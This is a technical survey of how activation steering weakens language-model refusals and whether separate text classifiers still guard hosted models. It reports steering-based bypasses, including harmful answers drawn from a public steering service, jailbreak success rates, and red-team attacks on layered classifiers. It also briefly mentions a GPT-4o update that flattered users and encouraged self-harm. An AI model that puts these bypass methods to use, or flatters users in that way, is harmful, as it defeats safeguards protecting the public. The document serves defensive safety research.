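# Text classifiers as a safeguard for language models whose users can steer activations

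## Steering a hosted model and what it does to refusals

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies usually offer their strongest models as hosted models, which run on the provider's own servers. Users can send requests to a hosted model but have no access to its weights, the numbers set by training. Providers guard such a model against misuse in two main ways. They train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. They can also add a text classifier, a separate model that takes the text of the prompt, the response or both and scores it for harm, so that the provider can block anything that scores too high.

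A few hosted models also have a steering interface, which lets users change the model's internal state while it writes. Users might steer a model to make it terser or keep it to one language, and researchers do it to study how the model works. Steering can also weaken refusals, often unintentionally. A text classifier is a separate program whose internal state users cannot change, so it can arguably keep working when refusals fail. How much it helps depends on whether the harm shows up in the text and how well the classifier recognises it.

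### What steering changes

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them based on the preceding tokens. A layer's output is called its activations (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025). Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that is often used in this research, has 32 layers, and each token's activation at a layer is 4,096 numbers long. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

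Many concepts that people recognise, such as a sentiment or a language, correspond roughly to directions in this space of activations. Steering exploits that. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activation x of each token with

x′ = x + αv

where v is a vector pointing in the chosen direction and α is the strength of the push. A positive α makes the concept more prominent in the text and a negative α makes it less so. The weights stay as they were, and without the added term the original model is back.

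A weak push does nothing visible, and a very strong one turns the output into nonsense. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, scale v to length one and measure α against the average length of the activations at that layer, so a coefficient of 0.75 adds a push three quarters as long as a typical activation. Even at 0.75, Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A steered model can therefore be about as competent as an unsteered one, and any harmful answer it gives may be competent too.

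The direction v usually comes from one of two places. The older recipe uses contrasting examples. Oozeer, Namjoo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, describe it as taking responses with and without some trait and finding the direction that separates them inside a middle layer. In the simplest version the researcher subtracts one set of activations from the other and averages:

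v = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

For example, xᵢ might be the activation for a plain question, and xᵢ⁺ the activation for the same question plus an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Whatever the two sets share cancels out. Any other difference between them stays in v along with the trait, which is one source of side effects.

The other source is a sparse autoencoder, a second, much smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a short list of ingredients and to rebuild the activation from that list. In the form Korznikov and colleagues give,

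z = TopK(Wₑᵀx), x̂ = W_d z

the code z has far more entries than x, but TopK keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero. With so few entries to work with, each one tends to settle on a single recognisable concept, such as Python programming. Researchers call these entries features. Every feature has its own column in the matrix W_d, and that column is a direction that can serve as v. Steering by features is convenient for users, who need no examples and can simply pick a concept from a labelled list.

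### Where users can steer

In 2024 Anthropic invited developers to test an interface that exposed some of the internal features of its Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*, Anthropic did not intend the interface for production use and reserved the right to change or withdraw it at any time. That December Goodfire, a company that builds tools for looking inside models, launched Ember, a hosted service for steering the features of two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

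By late 2026, the options had changed. Goodfire had deprecated its demo interface and API for sparse autoencoders, according to a February 2026 note at the top of its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Its newer platform, Silico, is available on request. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes it as a platform for companies that train or fine-tune their own models. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, still lets visitors steer models. Its guide, *Steering*, explains how to choose a hosted model, add any feature the site lists and set the strength with a slider. Users who sign in can also enter their own vector, number by number. Neuronpedia supports chat and reasoning models and offers the same functions through an API.

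These services differ considerably in how much control they give users. Anthropic's testers chose from steering options that Anthropic had selected, whereas users who supply a custom vector can steer the model in any direction.

### Why refusals give way

Training a model to refuse adjusts the same weights it uses for everything else, rather than adding a separate check. After training, harmful requests produce activations that make a refusal likely. A user who can change those activations can therefore change the model's response, including whether it refuses.

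Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, give a simplified account of how this might work. They found that a linear classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy by looking at the model's activations, at layer after layer. Suppose, then, that the model refuses when a score ⟨w, x⟩, the activation measured along some direction w, is high enough. Steering changes the score to

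⟨w, x + αv⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩ + α⟨w, v⟩

If the last term is negative and large enough, a harmful request ends up on the harmless side of the line. This can happen even if the person who chose v wasn't thinking about refusal, because v only has to point partly away from w.

Timing matters as well. A response y of many tokens has the probability

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) · P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

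where x is now the request. Safety training seems to act mostly on the first factor: once a response has opened with an apology it tends to go on refusing, and once it has opened with a cheerful agreement it tends to go on helping. Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models position by position, and the gap was widest over the first few tokens and then settled down. A small nudge at the start can decide the rest.

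The linear account has trouble explaining why random directions also weaken refusal. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. The typical cosine between them is about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so a push at a coefficient of 0.75 moves the activation along w by only about 1% of its length. Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless got harmful answers this way. They also found almost no overlap between a known refusal direction and the autoencoder features that had weakened refusal. They suggest that steering disturbs the process by which the model arrives at a refusal in its early and middle layers. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) instead attributes the effect to overlap between steering vectors and the part of the activation space that carries refusal behaviour. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to,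 because the second concerns vectors aimed at particular behaviours and a whole subspace rather than a single direction. Still, nobody has shown that a vector's overlap with refusal is enough to predict its effect.

A text classifier has its own weights and receives only text, and the interface never adds αv to its activations.

### How often steered models comply

The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content. Korznikov and colleagues took 100 harmful requests in ten categories from a public benchmark, JailbreakBench. Without steering, their models complied with none of them. They then steered each model along 1,000 random directions, at strengths that left its general ability nearly intact. Averaged over directions and requests, compliance rose to 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from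 Alibaba. The rate varied widely by category. On the Llama model, it was 13% for requests about fraud and deception and 0.1% for requests for sexual content.

With 1,000 autoencoder features in place of random directions, Llama-3.1-8B again averaged 4.6% on the full set of requests, though the comparison is not exact because the features were applied at a slightly later layer. The paper also reports that features are more harmful than random directions by one to four points under identical conditions, but that result rests on a single harmful request. The evidence that interpretable features are more dangerous than random directions is therefore weak. Being about as dangerous is still a serious problem for an interface whose selling point is that users can see what they are turning up.

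The 4.6% average is the chance that one randomly chosen feature gets one randomly chosen harmful request through, but users can choose both. Of the 1,000 features, 817 got at least one harmful request through, and 353 did so for five or more (a figure caption in the same paper gives 668, so the second count is uncertain). The most effective feature worked on 35 of the 100 requests, and features near the top had labels as innocuous as "brand identity". When the researchers deliberately tried to defeat refusals, they reached 63.4% compliance on Falcon3-7B and 50.4% on Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model they tested, but the same approach did poorly on Qwen2.5-32B. They also got harmful answers by using the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public service at its default settings, even though Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety* lists input and output filters among Ember's safeguards.

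Developers can do similar damage by steering a model themselves, even for a harmless purpose. Xiong and colleagues considered a company that steers its own model while outsiders can only send it prompts. They built one vector from 100 innocuous instructions to make the model refuse less often, and another to make it answer in JSON. The first cut the refusal rate of Gemma-7B, a Google model, on harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the share of valid JSON on all three models they tested. But both vectors also increased compliance with harmful requests, measured on 400 from another benchmark, HarmBench. The first raised Llama-3-8B's compliance rate from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector, though seemingly unrelated to safety, raised Llama-2-7B's from 0% to 11.5%.

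Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, then worked even better. One automated jailbreak method succeeded 77% of the time on plain Llama-2-7B, 95% with the compliance vector, and 88.75% with the JSON vector. The abstract of *Steering Externalities* for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

Better vectors might solve this by changing only the intended behaviour, a property researchers call specificity. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (Goyal and Daumé) tested specificity by steering models of up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The paper compared five steering methods, each in a form designed to preserve refusal of truly harmful requests. The methods mostly preserved refusal of plain harmful requests,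 with changes in the safety score, which runs from 0 to 1, ranging from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.05.

When Goyal and Daumé put jailbreak text in front of the same requests, the score fell by between 0.05 and 0.30 for every method on every model. The method with the smallest drop had also badly damaged the model's fluency. One method first removes the part of its steering direction that lies along the direction of genuine refusal. On the 8B Llama model, it left refusal of plain harmful requests almost unchanged, but safety under jailbreaks dropped from 0.55 to 0.30. A provider that tested such a vector only on plain harmful requests would have approved it.

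Steering can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them, and it is hard to predict which from the vector's label. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* covers six models between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Depending on the behaviour the vectors targeted, the success rate of jailbreaks rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. On the Qwen 14B model, steering towards "self-awareness" raised the rate on harmful requests from 4% to 42%.

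These percentages are not directly comparable, because the teams used different requests, steering strengths and judges. Each judge was a model that read the response and decided whether it was harmful. Korznikov and colleagues checked theirs against people and found it right in 94% of the cases it marked as harmful. That figure does not cover harmful answers the judge missed, which would make the true rates higher than the reported ones.

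All of these results come from open-weight models, most of them small and one or more generations old. Published compliance rates for closed models under steering are scarce because only the provider, or someone the provider gives access to, can steer them. Steering may weaken refusals less in a current frontier model than in a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, but the 50.4% result on Llama-3.1-70B gives little reason to assume that size alone would protect them. A provider that wants to know its own model's compliance rate will have to measure it.

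## Why steering does not switch off a classifier that reads text

The argument for relying on a text classifier when refusals give way comes from following the user's vector through the system.

### Where the vector goes

A user of a steering interface chooses a prompt x and a vector v. (The strength and the layer can count as part of v.) The model M then writes a response y:

y ~ M(x, v)

The ~ means that the model draws y at random from its probabilities, so the same x and v can produce different responses. Around the model the provider runs an input check f, which scores the prompt, and an output check g, which scores the response together with the prompt. The user receives y only if

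f(x) < s and g(x, y) < t

where s and t are thresholds set by the provider.

The steering vector appears in the line for the model but not in the line for the checks. It can change the response y drastically, but the classifier g would give y the same score if an unsteered model had written it for the same prompt.

A jailbreak prompt is text, so an input check reads it too, and wording that confuses the model may also confuse the classifier. A steering vector acts only on the model, so someone who relies on steering can leave the harmful request in plain words, which should be the easiest case for an input check. Users can combine the two, and jailbreaks worked better on the models that Xiong and colleagues had steered, so this advantage helps the provider more against careless users than against determined ones.

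The chance that a harmful request ends with harmful text reaching the user is then

P(delivered) = P(f passes x) × P(y is harmful, given x and v) × P(g misses y)

The three rates are the input check's pass rate, the model's compliance rate and the output check's miss rate (one minus its recall). Steering raises the compliance rate directly. It cannot affect the pass rate for a given prompt, because the classifier f does not take the steering vector v as input. The argument for text classifiers is that steering does not change the miss rate either.

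That last step needs more than g being a fixed function, because a miss rate is an average over the texts that arrive, and steering changes which texts arrive. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives an example from another setting, the checks that screen an AI agent's actions before they run. One check, a set of 174 fixed text patterns, missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 52.9% in another, although nobody was trying to get around it. The low figure is optimistic because the developers had already added rules for cases that the first collection exposed, and the other collection covered kinds of action that the rules did not target. But the patterns were identical in both tests, so the gap came from the difference in text.

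### A worked example

Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests that all pass the input check, and steering raises the compliance rate from 1% to 17%. These numbers are invented, though 17% is well within the range researchers have measured on steered models.

| | Unsteered | Steered, same miss rate | Steered, higher miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts | 10 | 170 | 170 |
| Miss rate of the output check | 5% | 5% | 20% |
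| Harmful responses delivered | 0.5 | 8.5 | 34 |

At a 5% miss rate, the classifier stops 19 of every 20 harmful drafts, with or without steering. The 8.5 harmful responses that get through from the steered model are fewer than the 10 that the unsteered model would have delivered without a classifier, so in this example the classifier roughly makes up for the lost refusals.

Users still receive 17 times as much harmful text as they did before steering. To return to the original level of 0.5, the provider would need a classifier that misses only about 0.3% of harmful text. The argument therefore supports the claim that the classifier still works, but not that the system is as safe as it was. If the classifier is worse at reading harmful steered text and misses 20% of it, the amount users receive rises to 34, or 68 times the original level.

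### What has to be true

The miss rate stays put under four conditions:

1. The classifier reads nothing that the user has edited.
2. The harm is legible in the text.
3. The classifier judges steered text as well as it judges ordinary text.
4. Only screened text leaves the system.

"Edited" here refers to the model's internal state. Users write the prompt and influence the response, so a text classifier always reads words that someone may have chosen to fool it. But it must not read the activations that v has changed, which are what a probe reads. The industry body Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes classifiers that are other instances of the guarded model, prompted to judge whether a text is harmful. This arrangement works as long as the serving software adds v only while the model writes the user's response. A less obvious way to break the condition is to add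 v to the classifying instance as well, which lets the user steer the classifier too.

Text can fail to reveal harm even without steering, for instance when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. A classifier that sees one exchange at a time can't detect harm that no single exchange shows, but the provider still has to deal with that harm.

Steered text is often odd, so we can't assume it resembles ordinary text. When Korznikov and colleagues turned up a "Portuguese" feature in Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered a harmful request in Portuguese. A classifier trained mostly on English could well be weaker in that language. With the "brand identity" feature, some responses opened with a disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content. A classifier that gave a lot of weight to the opening might mistake such a response for a refusal.

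The requirement that only screened text leaves the system is mostly a matter of engineering. Many services show a response as the model writes it, so if the output check runs only at the end, the user has already read whatever it blocks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, classifiers trained for the purpose can check a response during generation, so the provider can stop it partway. The system may also output more than text. A steering interface might display activations, and a model that can use tools might act on a harmful plan without ever sending it to the user as a response.

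A provider can decide through its system's design what the classifier reads and what leaves the system, but only testing can show whether harm is recognizable in the text and how well the classifier works on steered text.

### Why the argument needs a hosted model

All of this assumes that the provider runs the code. Someone who has the weights can run the model without f and g, which sets both the pass rate and the miss rate to 100%. Delivered harm then equals the compliance rate, or 170 responses in the example.

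*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls input and output filters valuable to release alongside an open model but trivial for its users to disable, and therefore leaves them off its list of safeguards specific to open models. The provider of a hosted model can also watch for misuse, enforce its usage policy and reverse its decisions about the model. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has no comparable way to recall gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

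Text classifiers on a hosted service are a weaker safeguard when users can also download the model. The two Llama models that Goodfire offered through Ember are open, so a user whom Ember's filters blocked could download the same model and steer it at home. The filters still keep the service from producing harmful text, and they stop people who lack the skill or hardware to run the model themselves, but they do much less to keep its capabilities from a determined user. Filters protect most when the model is closed, as with the versions of Claude that Anthropic let developers steer in 2024, because the filtered service is the only way to reach it.

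### Whether the model has to be robust at all

A classifier can replace refusals that steering has weakened. Some AI safety researchers go further and argue that a company hosting its own model can prevent the worst misuse even if anyone can get past the model's refusals.

Their reasoning starts from how much help a dangerous project would need. A small group without expert knowledge who wanted to build a biological weapon would probably need a great deal of advice, spread over hundreds of queries, and the provider only has to catch one of them to ban the user and call the police. Suppose the project takes 100 queries and the monitoring catches each with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching at least one is

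1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

This calculation doesn't depend on the compliance rate, so the chance of exposing the user would still be 99.4% even if the steered model never refused anything. Monitoring that misses 19 out of 20 harmful queries would be a very poor filter, but here it is nearly certain to expose the user.

This argument is strong for the kind of harm it was designed for, but it depends heavily on the number of queries. The chance of catching the user drops to about 23% at five queries and 5% at one. Fraud is close to the one-query case, since a single convincing scam email can do harm. It was also the category in which the steered Llama model complied most often. More capable models may give more help in each answer, so other harms may also come to need fewer queries. A ban also does little if the user can open a new account, so the provider needs to know who its customers are.

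The calculation also assumes that each query is an independent chance to catch the user. If the monitoring has a blind spot for how one person phrases things, that blind spot will affect all hundred queries. In the extreme case, where it catches either all of a user's queries or none, the chance of catching the user falls back to 5%.

### When safeguards fail together

The same problem arises between safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the measures add no protection. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), the nuclear industry requires its safety layers to be independent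 so that a single cause cannot defeat several at once.

Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. If two checks miss a share p₁ and p₂ of the same harmful inputs, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to define what a stack of safeguards is worth. Simple multiplication is the special case ρ = 0. A positive ρ shrinks the benefit of adding a second check, but the benefit disappears only if the second check blocks nothing that the first lets through.

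Yang measured how far two checks fall short of independence, using 560 dangerous agent actions. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which gives a ρ of about 0.43. Pairing the fixed patterns with one judge worked far better. The patterns missed 13.4%, the judge missed 10.5%, and both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, almost exactly the rate expected under independence.

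A check's accuracy when used alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. An extra pack of rules cut the patterns' miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. The results are limited because Yang tested agent actions rather than conversations, and nobody was adapting to the checks. The near-independence also held only partly on the collection where the patterns missed over half of the dangerous actions.

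In the worked example, adding a second output classifier that also misses 5% would cut the 8.5 delivered responses to 0.4 if its errors were independent of the first classifier's, but only to 3.9 if the errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.43. An input check and an output check built on similar language models are likely to behave more like Yang's two judges than like the patterns and the judge. The provider therefore has to measure the output check's miss rate on drafts whose prompts have already passed the input check, because those are the drafts it will receive.

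Steering the guarded model does not change a separate classifier that reads its text, but the classifier may still miss the same dangers as the model if it is a copy of that model or was trained on data from it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues, whom the same paper cites, found this pattern among programs written by twelve language models.

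Steering can be a common cause of failure for safeguards that work through the steered model, but not for those separate from it. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small open model and attacked them with prompts. Five of the seven worked through the guarded model, for example by reading its activations or token probabilities, so a user who steered the model would interfere with all five. A separate text classifier clearly worked, cutting the success rate of the main attack from 74% to 3%. A voting scheme that queried the model several times cut it to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the classifier 19% of the time, so the 3% result is weak evidence of how the classifier would fare against other attackers, including those who use steering vectors, which the study did not test.

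Even with no common cause, a model and a classifier can fail on the same requests because those requests are hard to judge. In the same experiments, request difficulty accounted for 71% of the association among the safeguards other than the text classifier. Under steering, this could help the provider slightly. The few harmful requests that get past an unsteered model are probably the ambiguous ones, which are also hard for a classifier. Steering also lets plainly harmful requests through, and those should be easier to catch. The classifier's miss rate could then fall as the number of harmful drafts rises, unless the oddness of steered text raises it again.

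## How input, output and exchange classifiers work

Much of the public evidence on text classifiers comes from Anthropic, which designed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks and tested them with unsteered models. The effect of a steering vector on each type of classifier must therefore be inferred mainly from what that type reads.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that define permitted and restricted categories of content. Its constitution for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts advice on acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals.

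To turn the rules into training data, the team used a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but never trained to refuse. It wrote prompts for every category, with harmful and harmless responses to each, and another model removed accidental refusals. The team then translated and reworded the examples and restyled some as known jailbreaks, so that the training data would include the same content in many forms. They also added a large amount of ordinary harmless text. Finally, they further trained existing language models on all of this data to label text as harmful or harmless. When the policy changes, the provider can edit the rules and generate new data without collecting examples by hand.

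The permitted categories matter as much as the restricted ones. In one experiment, adding synthetic examples of permitted content to the general pool of harmless training text improved robustness by over 40%. This is probably because a provider sets the blocking threshold by how many harmless exchanges it is willing to block. A classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with dangerous chemistry needs a more lenient threshold, which lets more harmful text through.

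The team also got better classifiers by starting from a base model, which has had no assistant training, than from a finished assistant. They suspect that the assistant's tendency to refuse conflicted with the constitution's definition of harm.

A classifier trained this way is trained to detect only what its constitution restricts. Sharma and colleagues didn't train theirs to recognise plans for a bank robbery, for example, and a weapons classifier would not flag fraud.

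### The input classifier

The provider inserts the conversation into a template that describes the task and ends in an unfinished verdict. The input classifier then predicts the next word, and the probability it assigns to "harmful" is the score f(x).

This score is the same for every steering vector v, so the classifier can't see anything that v adds to the request.

A vector can add a topic that the prompt doesn't mention. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), researchers built vectors for individual concepts by recording a model's activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average activation for 152 neutral words. They then added these vectors to the model's activations on other prompts. Suppose a user types "Tell me a story" and adds a vector for volcanoes. The model may well tell a story about volcanoes, but the classifier receives only the request for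 a story, so it would give that prompt the same score whatever concept the vector represented.

A vector can represent a task as well as a topic. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes work by Todd and colleagues, who condensed the task shown in a set of worked examples into a vector. When they added this vector to a model's activations, the model performed the task.

The input check's pass rate is therefore fixed for a given prompt, but a user can pass more often by writing a blander prompt and letting the vector supply the rest. Vectors like these seem to convey only a topic or a type of task, so someone who wants specific details probably still has to ask for them in words. But we don't know how much of a harmful request a vector could replace, so a cautious provider would assume that all steered requests pass the input check, as the 1,000 requests in the worked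 example did.

Even without steering, a prompt is a poor guide to how a model will respond. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts. All seven did so for 18 prompts, and exactly one did so for 159. A label on the prompt alone could not have predicted which models would comply. A steered model is in effect another model that may respond differently to the same prompt, and each new steering vector creates one more.

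The input classifier can't detect the effects of steering until the second turn. Sharma and colleagues' template contains the whole conversation, so when the user sends a second prompt, the classifier also processes the model's first response, which the steering vector helped to shape. By then it is too late to withhold that response, but the provider can still end the conversation.

### The output classifier

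An output classifier reads the response, which reflects the effects of steering with whichever vector the user chose. To catch harmful text before the user reads it, Sharma and colleagues' output classifier scores the response after every token, and the provider stops the response as soon as a score exceeds the threshold t.

The score after k tokens, p_k, estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. The training loss is

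L = λ·L_text + Σ BCE(h, p_k)

where the sum runs over all positions k in the response, and h is 1 if the full response is harmful and 0 if not. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the right answer. The term L_text rewards the classifier for still predicting ordinary text well, which keeps it from overfitting, and λ sets its weight. Every partial response carries the label of the whole, so the classifier learns to anticipate where a response is heading.

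One more detail brings training closer to real use. If q_k is the classifier's raw estimate at position k, the score during training is

p_k = (1 − ω)·q_k + ω·max(q₁, …, q_k)

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. By the end, the score is the highest estimate so far. This matches the service, where the provider cannot take back a decision to stop. The team didn't use the maximum from the start because only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights, which makes training unstable.

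Some of Korznikov and colleagues' steered responses opened with a disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content. Scoring every token is useful against such responses because the classifier keeps scoring after the opening, which may score low.

The classifier can also stop a response too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts. They took each response that the output classifier had blocked and cut it off where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts, the part that the user would already have seen was harmful. In a separate test, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response, which made one person's attack look at first like a complete success.

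The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming classifier from Alibaba that labels the prompt and then every token of the response as safe, unsafe or controversial. *SentGuard* (2026) instead checks after each sentence, which reduced unsafe text by an average of 64 to 451 tokens, depending on the test, compared with checking only the full response. It needs no change to the guarded model, so a provider could use it with a steered model.

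Classifiers can often detect a harmful response early in the text. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on full responses and then tested them on only the beginnings. Given the first 30% of a response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response performance. Relying on early detection would be risky for steered models, which may begin to refuse and then comply.

### Tests by paid attackers

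Sharma and colleagues tested their first system with red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and about 183 actively took part. Each received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets answers to nearly all the questions in a domain. The team focused on universal jailbreaks because a dangerous project takes many queries.

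For each question, the team made a checklist of the key information in helpful-only models' answers. A language model scored the red-teamer's answer against the checklist, and the answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the helpful-only models' average.

The red-teamers submitted 113 reports over an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report answered more than five. This first system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it much too strict for real use.

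The team then took a tenth of the red-teamers' prompts and measured how often they succeeded against different sets of safeguards:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | about 14% |
| The same model with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to steering. A helpful-only model roughly approximates a model that has been steered not to refuse, and on these prompts refusal training reduced harm by only about two percentage points. The classifiers removed nearly all of the rest. If they caught the same share of harmful text from the helpful-only model, they would cut its harm from 16% to about 0.6%.

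The comparison favors the classifiers in some ways. People had written these prompts to get past refusals, so the refusals were bound to look weak, and the team tested the classifiers only with the model's refusals intact. The larger problem is that most of the improvement came from the input classifier, which a steering vector might help someone avoid. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the successful attacks that the input classifier let through. That is much lower than the 95% recall in the worked example, but attacks that get past one classifier are probably harder than average to detect.

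In a larger automated test, the team generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons and used improved classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that accompanied the paper, reports that the prompts worked 86% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its own refusals, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The 86% rate is much higher than the unguarded rate in the red-team comparison because the team had discarded prompts that didn't get harmful answers from a helpful-only model, whereas many of the red-teamers had altered their questions until the answers were no longer very harmful.

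The page also describes a week-long public demo in February 2025, in which 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions. Four succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, which made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker.

### The exchange classifier

The first system was weak because one classifier read the prompt and another read the response, so neither saw the two together. Some attacks spread a request across the prompt so that no part looked harmful, and others produced responses that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. Even in an ordinary conversation, a response like "Use the second one, and double the amount" could be about paint or explosives.

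*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output checks with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first and then, as the model writes, scores the response in batches of tokens, taking the prompt into account. This needed no special training because the input classifier had already learned to judge whole conversations, so the researchers used it on the response too.

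The team again paid people to attack both systems, this time with eight target questions. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half as much detail as the answers of a model without safeguards. The red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers (about 1.9 per 100,000) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (about 0.9 per 100,000). Four of the 13 attacks on the older system worked on all eight questions, and red-teamers reported that finding one took 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

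The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If both systems had been equally vulnerable per query, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier work had found that the whole system's robustness depends most on the classifier. The older system also used a smaller model to read responses, so some of the gain may come from using a more capable model and not from reading the prompt alongside the response.

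Mishra and colleagues give separate evidence that classifiers do better when given both the prompt and the response. Their best classifier, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama Guard, scored 0.885 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.04. Given only the prompt, it scored 0.052. The other four classifiers dropped less, from 0.65–0.71 to 0.38–0.51. All five were trained on prompts paired with responses, so classifiers built for prompts alone might do better.

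Steering could remove some of the exchange classifier's advantage over an output classifier. If the steering vector supplies part of the request, the prompt that the exchange classifier reads is incomplete. A response that is harmful on its face should still get a high score. But when a response makes sense only in light of the full request, the exchange classifier can do little more than an output classifier could.

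Later work also found ways past the exchange classifier by prompting alone. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports an automated attack that got 92–100% of harmful biology queries past Anthropic's deployed classifier on three Claude models. Results depend heavily on the attacker and the method. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which used random search and expert-chosen combinations, found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but many for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those tests covered each company's safeguards as a whole, so classifiers may explain only part of the difference between the models.

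### The two-stage cascade

Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade of two text classifiers. A small one reads all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second one about three times its size, which decides whether to block. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones, whose 2001 object detector used a simple first layer to discard most of an image and ran heavier computation only on the unclear parts.

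The first stage can afford to be suspicious because it never refuses anyone by itself. The team set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries:

| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
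| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage text cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The cascade matched the exchange classifier's rate under test conditions that probably made attacks easier to find. For the cascade, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the rewards and gave red-teamers sample questions with their grading checklists. No attack in the programme got fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside it found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

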